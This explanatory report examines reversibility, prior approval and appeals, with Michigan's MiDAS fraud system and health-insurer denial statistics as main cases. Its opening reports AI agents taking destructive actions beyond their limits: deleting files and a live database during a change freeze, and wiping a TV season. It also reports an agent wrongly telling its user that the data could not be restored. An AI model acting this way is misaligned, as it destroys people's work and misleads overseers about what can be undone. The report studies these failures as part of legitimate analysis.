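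Several other recoveries also relied on copies or tools outside the agent's control. In November 2026, an agent deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the files were recovered from Dropbox's version history. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told its user that he could not restore the data, but he did, which shows that an agent's own report is a poor guide to whether its action is reversible.

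Sometimes deleted work cannot be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a 2026 case in which an agent reportedly wiped a finished television season from a production server. Months of editing were lost, and the programme could not air.

### When waiting does the damage

Critics of prior approval point out that delay is irreversible too. Sunstein (2008) accepts that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time only moves forward. Delaying an oil project by five years means nobody can have the oil during that time. Lost time may matter far more to a patient who needs urgent treatment or a family with no income, and the kidney formula harmed people by making them wait.

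This objection is decisive against any rule that assumes doing nothing is safe, but prior approval can still be justified where a wrong action would be much worse than a delay. The organisation has to compare the harm of letting a wrong decision through with the harm of holding up a right one.

Suppose a hospital's software starts 1,000 urgent treatments, 20 of which would harm the patient. If a person had to approve each treatment first, they would catch ten of the harmful ones but delay the 980 correct ones by a day. Even before counting staff time, approval is worthwhile only if one harmful treatment is worse than 98 of those delays.

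The hospital could instead hold only the 100 riskiest-looking treatments for approval. If 16 of the 20 errors are among them, and the approver again catches half, prior approval spares eight patients a harmful treatment and delays 84 correct treatments. Prior approval is then worthwhile if one harmful treatment is worse than about ten and a half delays.

Waiting for approval can also cause harm, depending on the decision being held. Someone already receiving a benefit keeps getting paid while a decision to stop it is on hold, but a new applicant whose grant is on hold gets no money from it in the meantime. An agency can therefore require approval for refusals and let grants take effect at once, or pay new applicants provisionally while it checks their claims.

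Provisional payments can also cause an irreversible loss if the agency pays ineligible people and cannot recover the money. *Irreparable Benefits* (Lichtman, 2007) argues that courts deciding on an injunction should consider the permanent, undeserved gain a wrong order can give one side, as well as the permanent loss it can impose on the other. Such gains affect how people behave. For example, if claimants know that an agency never recovers provisional payments, some may apply without being eligible. An agency should weigh this risk, but a few weeks of overpayment will often do less harm than an eviction.

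Nannini and colleagues want developers of AI agents to document the consequences of not acting as well as those of acting. They also suggest that a system should pause only the steps that depend on a disputed action. An agent waiting for permission to pay a supplier could then continue to reconcile the accounts, as long as that work did not rely on the payment.

### Making actions reversible

Organisations can often change how reversible an action is. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by direct command. Abdelwahab explains that the software schedules the volume for later deletion instead of deleting it immediately. An email service can similarly hold a message briefly before sending it, and a bank can hold a large payment to a new recipient.

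These delays help only if someone notices the mistake and responds before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday, before most office staff return. A company that checks its systems once a week needs to keep deleted data for longer than a week.

A backup can undo a deletion only if it survives whatever destroyed the original and can be restored. If the same access token can delete both, one mistaken command may remove them together. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that after an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. The owner then added more backups in more places, tested every day that he could restore them, and turned on deletion protection, none of which changed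 the agent itself.

Keeping backups so that actions can be reversed requires storage and also creates security and privacy risks. Each backup is another copy that someone could steal, and it may preserve personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase. Backups also can't undo a disclosure. If an agent sends medical records to the wrong person, restoring the hospital's files doesn't remove the recipient's copy. Holding the message for review before it is sent gives someone a chance to prevent the disclosure, if they check it in time.

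## What happened in Michigan when automated fraud findings took effect at once?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently and then start collecting the money. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* traces the project to the recession. In 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and around that time state auditors found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

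A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended a form of prior approval in which the software would propose a decision and an examiner would review it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, issued in December 2020. An examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would still have been easier. The agency instead automated the whole process.

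### How MiDAS decided a case

Many accounts of MiDAS rely on a lawsuit by Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, took the facts in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) from their complaint, because a court must treat plausible allegations as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case at an early stage. The evidence that the two sides later gathered confirmed much of the complaint and corrected some of it.

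MiDAS first compared claimants' records with information from employers and other government bodies. The complaint alleged that the system searched claims from as far back as six years before its launch. A mismatch could open a fraud case, and the software did not check whether the employer had made the mistake.

Some mismatches came from the way the agency calculated earnings. Employers reported wages by quarter, but benefits depended on weekly earnings, so MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Australia also used this method to calculate benefit debts. Someone who was out of work for eight weeks and then earned $6,500 in the last five weeks of the quarter would average $500 a week over all 13 weeks. That person would appear to have hidden $500 of wages in each of the eight weeks on benefits.

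The records of Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, appear to show this calculation. In its notice, the agency listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and demanded that she repay $362 for each week, or $4,706 in total. It added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method but does not prove that the result was wrong.

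MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with answers to choose from such as "I needed the money". Unlike the agency's previous form, it gave no facts about the accusation and did not warn that silence would lead to a fraud finding.

Claimants had 10 days to answer online, or 14 by mail. If they did not reply in time, the software recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose. The District Court noted that the software could not determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead anyone.

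After a fraud finding, claimants received a demand to repay the benefits, plus a penalty and interest. They had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS triggered the seizure of their tax refunds, and the agency took part of their wages if the refunds did not cover the debt.

| Detail | Allegation accepted for the 2019 ruling | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the finding | Software alone, until August 2015 | Software or staff, following the same rules |
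| How claimants heard of the questionnaire | Through online accounts, many of them dormant, with no email or letter | By email and online account, or by post, sometimes to an old address |
| When benefits stopped | Immediately | Notices ended benefits on active claims, but the four plaintiffs remaining in 2023 were no longer receiving any |
| Penalty | Four times the benefits received or sought | Two to four times the overpayment, depending on its size |
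| When staff looked at a case | Only on appeal | Staff opened some cases and investigated others before the finding |
| Seizure of wages and refunds | Without a hearing | After 30 days without an appeal |

The 30 days worked like a waiting period before collection, but helped only people who knew about the finding. The complaint alleged that the vast majority of claimants found out too late. The agency also did not tell claimants in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

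Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency put a questionnaire in her online account in May 2014, found fraud a year later because she had not answered, and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. Her behaviour was careless but predictable in someone who has finished dealing with an agency, and it was not evidence of fraud.

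The agency mailed Kristen Mendyk's notices to an address she had left. Between May 2014 and July 2016, the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. In October 2016 the agency reconsidered her case and mailed her the new decision, but that letter came back as undeliverable too. Mendyk accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. How much she knew about her case is disputed, because her file showed regular visits to her online account from January 2014.

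### The agency's count of its own errors

In August 2017 the agency finished reviewing the fraud cases from those 22 months, which involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results, and the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the exact number of reversals.

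| Fraud cases, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Findings the agency reversed in its review |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | Outside the review |
| Never appealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,200 |
| Never appealed, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44%, or about 9,900 |
| All cases never appealed | 62,784 | 70%, or 43,928 |

People appealed 4,955 of the 67,739 cases, or about 7%. The agency later judged that about 70% of the cases nobody appealed were wrong. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings. In the loss model, this is a very low value of *q*, the share of errors that later review finds. It rose only because the agency reopened cases without waiting for complaints.

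News reports usually give a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases decided by computer, in which reviewers overturned 20,965 findings and upheld 1,462. The Sixth Circuit relied on the complaint in attributing the figure to Michigan's Auditor General, although the judges noticed that the complaint's dates were inconsistent.

The agency conducted the review itself. Local television station FOX 17 (2016) reported the agency's announcement that it had finished the review, and the Associated Press (2017) described a state review requested by Congressman Sander Levin. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) adds that the US Department of Labor took part. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021),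 the plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that the state had never produced the auditor's report they had described, and that they had taken the number from news articles.

Michigan's Auditor General examined MiDAS. Of the computer-made fraud findings that were appealed, only 8% were upheld, the Associated Press reported.

The 93% and 85% figures are compatible if the first review covered worse cases. If the final count of 40,195 includes the original 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. An agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, so these figures are more credible as signs of a serious failure. But the agency was also under pressure from a lawsuit and Congress, and may have reversed some doubtful cases to get rid of them.

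Many claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed some repayment. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. But a fourfold fraud penalty could turn a mistaken $1,000 overpayment into a $5,000 bill, so most of the debt depended on whether the claimant had intended fraud.

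For most people, the agency reversed the finding before collecting any money. It refunded $5.4 million to 2,571 people after the first review, and refunds from all the reviews came to about $20.8 million. These sums do not include the harm to people who could not claim benefits again or who went bankrupt over debts they did not owe.

### Does 85% against 44% show the value of a human check?

The error rate was roughly half as high when an investigator was involved, but the comparison can't show that the investigator's involvement caused the difference, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. A case might have gone to an investigator because the claimant had replied or the employer had supplied more evidence, and such cases could have been easier to get right from the start.

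The figures also include only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. If an investigator reviewed a suspicious case and dropped it, that success is not counted in the 22,589. The 44% is therefore the share of errors among only the findings that investigators allowed through.

A calculation suggests how much the groups must have differed. If both groups began with 85 wrong cases in every 100, and investigators let all 15 correct ones through, they would have had to stop about 73 of the 85 wrong ones, or 86%, to bring the error rate down to 44%. That would be remarkable for staff who, according to the District Court, could apply the same decision rules as the software. When those rules required a fraud finding for an unanswered questionnaire, a person who followed them would make the same finding.

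It is unclear which findings staff made and which were automatic. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the computer log showed an automatic process moving her cases through the final stages within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. The software companies being sued argued that staff had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases and that fully automatic findings were a "myth". The judge replied that staff involvement made little difference if the rules compelled the result.

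The 44% figure is more useful on its own, because it shows that a large share of errors can remain even when a person is involved, especially if that person has no authority to depart from the rule that caused them.

### What caused the errors

In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its reasons for reversing 6,872 fraud findings. These findings came from 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part, so the reasons do not describe the cases decided by computer alone. The percentages in this table are from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The last column is an assessment of whether prior approval could have prevented the error.

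| Reason for the reversal | Share | Could an approver have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% | Yes, by insisting on weekly wage records |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | Yes, by contacting the claimant first |
| Information reached the agency after the decision | 7.5% | Only by waiting for it |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | Probably, by checking the claim |
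| The state's hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

The averaging cases, about 4,900 in all, share a systematic error. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging, and the agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often did not do. Some of the claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency never had the evidence to show it.

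An approver who only compared the finding with the agency's rules would have approved all these cases, since averaging was the rule. Prior approval would have helped if the approver had been required to see evidence of wages in the week concerned. Getting that evidence would have meant contacting employers who were slow to answer. The cost of this work, *w* in the loss model, is presumably part of what the agency had hoped to avoid.

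Lost and unreadable data caused other errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes records that had not transferred properly from the agency's old computer. MiDAS also could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate filing system, so a claimant could fax the right form and still receive a fraud finding. The agency would not confirm the data problem, so the share of errors it caused remains unknown.

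### Fifteen months of warnings

Judges who heard appeals identified problems with MiDAS early. In April 2014, Judge Winston Wheaton threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had accurately told the agency that he had quit his job. Wheaton blamed a glitch in MiDAS, and an agency representative at the hearing agreed that Kester had committed no fraud. In July, another judge wrote that the system could not read the information it needed.

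Each of these appeals corrected one case. The automatic findings continued for another 15 months, until 7 August 2015. If the agency issued findings at a steady rate, more than two-thirds of them came after Wheaton's decision. Meanwhile, the number of appeals of all kinds waiting for a judge grew, peaking at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

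People inside the agency also gave warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly advised against the rules for finding fraud. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said she switched off the automatic findings after staff told her that MiDAS was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. The District Court found no evidence to contradict her account.

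The following month, an official at the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not determine fraud. She disputed this reading of the regulations, but in November 2015 the department formally found that the agency had broken them. The Michigan Legislature then passed *House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy.

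Since August 2015, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The complaint alleged that about half of the findings were still invalid after people became involved, but there is no published count for the new process against which to check that claim.

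Correcting the old cases took two more years. In a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. It first focused on cases the computer had decided alone. In January 2017, after Levin raised concerns, it committed to reviewing cases that staff had handled. Someone MiDAS wrongly accused in October 2013 could have waited almost four years for a reversal.

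### Why the 2019 and 2023 rulings differ

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs sued agency officials personally. American officials have *qualified immunity*, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. The Sixth Circuit refused to grant it in January 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that the agency had cut off benefits and seized wages and refunds without adequate notice or a prior hearing, and the judges thought any reasonable official would have known that this was unlawful. The chance to appeal afterwards did not change the result, because the alleged losses came from the agency's established procedure, not from one employee's unauthorised mistake.

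Four years later, the same court granted immunity to the two officials still in the case. By then the trial judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, and four individuals remained. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Patti Jo Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* relied on evidence about those four. Each had finished receiving benefits before the fraud finding, and the agency had sent each one notices, with a right to appeal, before it took any money. No earlier case clearly prohibited that procedure.

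The two rulings do not contradict each other, and the judges said in 2023 that they had no doubts about the first. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and they did not rule on claimants who lost benefits they were still receiving.

The appeals court and the trial judge disagreed about when the decision took effect. The trial judge thought it took effect when the agency issued the finding, because by then the agency had ended the claimant's right to benefits and demanded repayment. The appeals court thought the loss came months or years later, when the state refused new benefits or seized money. On that view, an appeal within the 30 days is a check before the loss. The trial judge's view gives more weight to the debt and the accusation, which can affect someone before the state collects any money.

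### The $20 million settlement

Another group of claimants, led by Grant Bauserman, sued the agency in state court in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed their case to proceed, but only for people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In July 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution. The vote was four to three, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

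The two sides announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people were entitled to a share. The amounts varied but averaged about $6,250 before legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that everyone would receive more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation.

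The agency put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), so about 8% of them qualified for the settlement. Many of the others never had any money taken. But the cut-off date also excluded people whose wages or refunds the agency began seizing in 2014, when MiDAS had been running for only a few months and few claimants could have known that the system was at fault.

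## How many wrong decisions do complaints and appeals bring to light?

In Michigan, people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from the automated period, and the agency later reversed most of the rest. American health insurance allows a closer look at the same problem because many insurers have to report how often people appeal denials (refusals to pay), and federal auditors have separately checked a random sample of denials.

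### What a complaint requires

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980) divides the route to a complaint into three steps. People have to recognise that something has harmed them (naming), hold someone responsible for it (blaming), and ask for a remedy (claiming). In their example of asbestosis, shipyard workers who had installed insulation for years took trouble breathing for granted, and the disease could not lead to claims until they came to see it as a problem.

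To appeal an automated denial, a person must know about the decision, suspect that it is wrong, know that they can object, and have the time, the evidence and often the help to do so. If 70% of the people who reached each of these six hurdles got past it, only about 12% would appeal, because the losses multiply. A clearer letter that got everyone past one of the hurdles would raise the share to only about 17%.

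Many people do not know their appeal rights. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 KFF survey in which 40% of consumers believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert and 51% were unsure. Among people who had recently had a problem with their insurance, one in ten had filed a formal appeal, though not every problem is a wrong decision.

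*High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), covers private insurers that run Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It reports that state officials had found notices that omitted the reason for a denial or did not explain how to appeal. Patients who lose their appeal to the insurer can ask for a state hearing, but they then have to gather their records, present the case to a hearing officer and wait up to 90 days for an answer.

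Herd and Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides the burdens of dealing with an agency into learning about the rules, complying with them, and enduring the stress or stigma of the process. All three are harder for people who are ill, as patients appealing a denial of treatment usually are.

### Who gives up

Miller and Sarat surveyed about 5,000 American households around 1980 about disputes worth at least $1,000. Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim against the other side and 50 to a court case. Of every 1,000 discrimination grievances, 294 led to a claim and 8 to a court case. A person who suspects discrimination often cannot prove it, and may have to complain to the employer or landlord they still depend on.

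Many of the people who give up may have strong cases, as Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) suggests. The paper studied the closure of US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, so the closures disproportionately deterred applicants who would have qualified. The effect was largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. The study covered applications rather than appeals, but an appeal demands similar paperwork.

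McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) made the best-known argument for relying on complaints anyway. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, they compared two ways for a legislature to supervise government agencies. "Police patrols" examine a sample of an agency's actions, while "fire alarms" let citizens and interest groups report problems. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because a patrol spends most of its time on actions nobody objects to and may still miss the ones that upset voters.

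Appeals have the same advantage over random sampling, since reviewers work only on disputed cases. But many of the groups that alert a legislature have lawyers and lobbyists who watch for violations, while a patient has only the insurer's letter. When a patient doesn't appeal, the insurer may have decided correctly, or the patient may have given up.

### Denials after treatment

HealthCare.gov is the federal website where people in many states buy their own health insurance. In 2024 its insurers received 451 million claims from hospitals, doctors and other providers in their networks, and denied about 85 million of them. According to KFF, patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 3 in every 1,000. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its own counts give 63%. Based on those counts, patients won about 97,000 appeals, roughly one for every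 900 denied claims. Patients took at least 5,881 of the upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

These figures overstate the problem. The patient had already received the treatment, so the dispute was about the bill. Many denied claims also leave the patient with nothing to appeal, such as when a clinic sends the same bill twice. If the clinic corrects a mistake and files a new claim, the original can still count as a denial even after the insurer pays the new one.

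Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying claims were that the treatment was not medically necessary. Administrative problems accounted for 25%, services the policy excluded for 13%, and an unexplained "other" category for 36%. Insurers can list several reasons for one claim, so these percentages are not shares of denied claims. Nobody can tell from the data how many of the 85 million denials patients had grounds to contest.

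### Denials before treatment

A denial of prior authorization is more serious, because the patient may go without treatment. The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people entitled to Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled Americans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million requests that insurers denied wholly or partly in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those. That makes about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

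From 2026, insurers in several programmes must publish some prior authorization figures for the previous year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers.

| Insurance | Denial came | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, 2024 | After treatment | 0.3% | 34% |
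| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Before treatment | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Before treatment | No overall figure | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | Before treatment | No overall figure | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov, 2025 | Before treatment | No overall figure | 43% |

In Medicare Advantage, the fall from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 is not evidence of a trend. The 2025 figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members instead of its number of appeals. An insurer with many members and few appeals therefore counts for more than it would in the 2024 figure.

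### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to read an overturn rate of 80.7% as meaning that insurers get four denials in five wrong. But the figure describes only the denials that people appealed. Let *a* be the appeal rate and *v* the overturn rate. If every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong, *e*, would lie within these limits:

av ≤ e ≤ 1 − a(1 − v)

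For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the error rate for denials could be anywhere from 9%, if every denial that nobody appealed was right, to 98%, if every one of those was wrong.

The true figure may well be near the bottom of that range if people appeal selectively. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and patients appeal half of the wrong ones but only 2% of the right ones. They file about 82 appeals and win 65, so the overturn rate is 79% even though only 13% of the denials were wrong. Doctors have good reason to be selective, because each appeal takes time and they can often tell which records will persuade the insurer.

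An appeal can also succeed without showing that the original decision was wrong. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a required document. If an insurer approves a scan after the doctor sends the missing test result, both of its decisions may have been right on the evidence it had.

Overturn rates also vary with how often people appeal. The first three rows of this table come from June 2024 figures in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The other rows are 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, where the government makes the decision.

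| Denied request | Appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Non-emergency ambulance | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5% |
| Some outpatient hospital services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1% |
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1% |

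In each programme, the service with the lowest appeal rate had the highest overturn rate. This is consistent with only the clearest cases reaching an appeal, although insurers may also have had weaker grounds for denying nursing facility care than long-term care hospital stays. The overturn rate for nursing facility denials was almost three times that for long-term care hospital denials, but the share of all denials reversed was only slightly higher.

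### What auditors found without waiting for complaints

Narrowing the range requires examining denials that nobody appealed. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), auditors randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, then excluded three as ineligible. Medical billing experts checked whether the other 247 followed Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors read the records when the answer depended on the patient's medical needs.

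The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. In the same year, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 82% of the denials that people appealed.

One feature of the method tends to lower the estimate of wrong denials, and another may raise it. One doctor could decide that a denial was justified, but a panel of three had to agree before the auditors treated the care as necessary, which favoured the insurers. Some insurers had also applied extra criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and Medicare's guidance did not make clear whether they could, so the regulator might have accepted some of the denials that the auditors counted as wrong.

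ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that the insurers' trade group, America's Health Insurance Plans, called the findings misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, about 0.7% of all requests end in a wrong denial. That rate is low, but HHS OIG projected about 85,000 such denials a year at these 15 insurers alone.

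Insurers reversed about 21% of the wrong denials within three months, mostly because of appeals. This is the closest available estimate of *q*, the share of errors that later review finds, though it comes from a small number of cases and leaves out reversals after September 2019. Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that was appealed, but most people did not appeal.

Patients could lose time even when an appeal succeeded. One insurer denied a CT scan to a patient with endometrial cancer and reversed the decision five weeks after the original request. The doctors on the panel thought the first request had contained enough evidence.

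In another case, an insurer refused to pay for Botox to treat incontinence, saying it had no records of the patient's earlier use of the drug. It did have them, and it reversed the denial only after the auditors asked for the file. HHS OIG left such cases out of the 21% because nobody knows whether the insurers would otherwise have noticed their mistakes.

The audit also suggests that many successful appeals do not correct errors. In 2018, appeals overturned about 86,000 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials, or 5.7%. In the audit, 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed. If the two figures are comparable, about half of successful appeals reversed denials that the auditors would have accepted, perhaps because the doctor later supplied a missing document. But the confidence interval around the 2.8% reaches 5.7%, so the gap could be due to chance.

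The auditors separately examined denials of payment after treatment. They judged 18.1% of these wrong, and insurers had reversed about 35% of the wrong ones within three months. Hospitals and clinics dispute these denials. They have billing staff and are owed the money, which may explain why they recovered more than patients did, although the samples are too small to be sure.

### Automatic referral to an independent reviewer

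If a patient appeals a denial and the Medicare Advantage insurer upholds it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Patients in Medicaid plans have no such automatic medical review. They can ask for a state hearing, and 14 of the 37 states that HHS OIG surveyed also let them ask for an outside medical review.

Denials upheld on appeal are much more likely to get a second review when insurers must forward them. Of every 1,000 denials in Medicare Advantage in 2019, patients appealed about 75. Insurers reversed 62 and had to forward the other 13 for a second review. In Medicaid plans, patients appealed about 110 of every 1,000 denials and insurers upheld 70, but only one or two of those reached a state hearing.

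HHS OIG suggests that automatic referral also has a "sentinel effect", meaning that insurers examine appeals more carefully because they know an outsider will review any denial they uphold. In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 82% of appealed denials, compared with 36% for Medicaid plans. The independent reviewer then overturned only 9% of the denials that Medicare Advantage insurers referred to it, whereas outside medical reviewers for Medicaid overturned 46%.

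This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 9% and 46% are hard to compare. The two programmes cover different patients and treatments, and their reviewers see different sets of cases. The Medicare reviewer receives every upheld denial, while the Medicaid reviewers see only the 5% or so that patients chose to pursue, and those cases are probably stronger than average.

KFF offers a less flattering explanation for the reversals. Losing before the independent reviewer counts against an insurer's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes for each plan. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore find it cheapest to deny freely and reverse any denial that is appealed. If so, automatic referral helps only the patients who appeal.

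Neither explanation accounts for all the data. Automatic referral applies equally to long-term care hospitals, yet insurers overturned only 36% of those denials, compared with 95% for nursing facilities. Insurers may defend the hospital denials harder because a long-term hospital stay costs Medicare about $43,000 on average, compared with $16,000 for a nursing facility stay, or they may have better grounds for those denials. Overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation also ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Differences between the insurers' patients are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

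### The nH Predict lawsuit

The most widely quoted error rate for an insurer's software is really an overturn rate. The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. In November 2023, families of former patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used the software instead of proper medical review to cut off payment for care.

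The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth AI-denial lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed denials like his won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. News reports and social media posts have turned the first figure into a "90% error rate".

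If both allegations are true, patients appealed 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18. By the formula above, the software's error rate could be anywhere between 0.2% and almost 100%. The appeal rate is the more worrying number, because UnitedHealth would have learned almost nothing from appeals about the other 9,980 denials.

Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, notes that UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the software's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target could let the software determine the outcome even if an employee formally made each decision. The court must decide whether that happened in these patients' cases.

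So far the court has ruled only on preliminary matters. The judge held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but allowed them to argue that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its own coverage document, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

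UnitedHealth has since asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth had raised the point too late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

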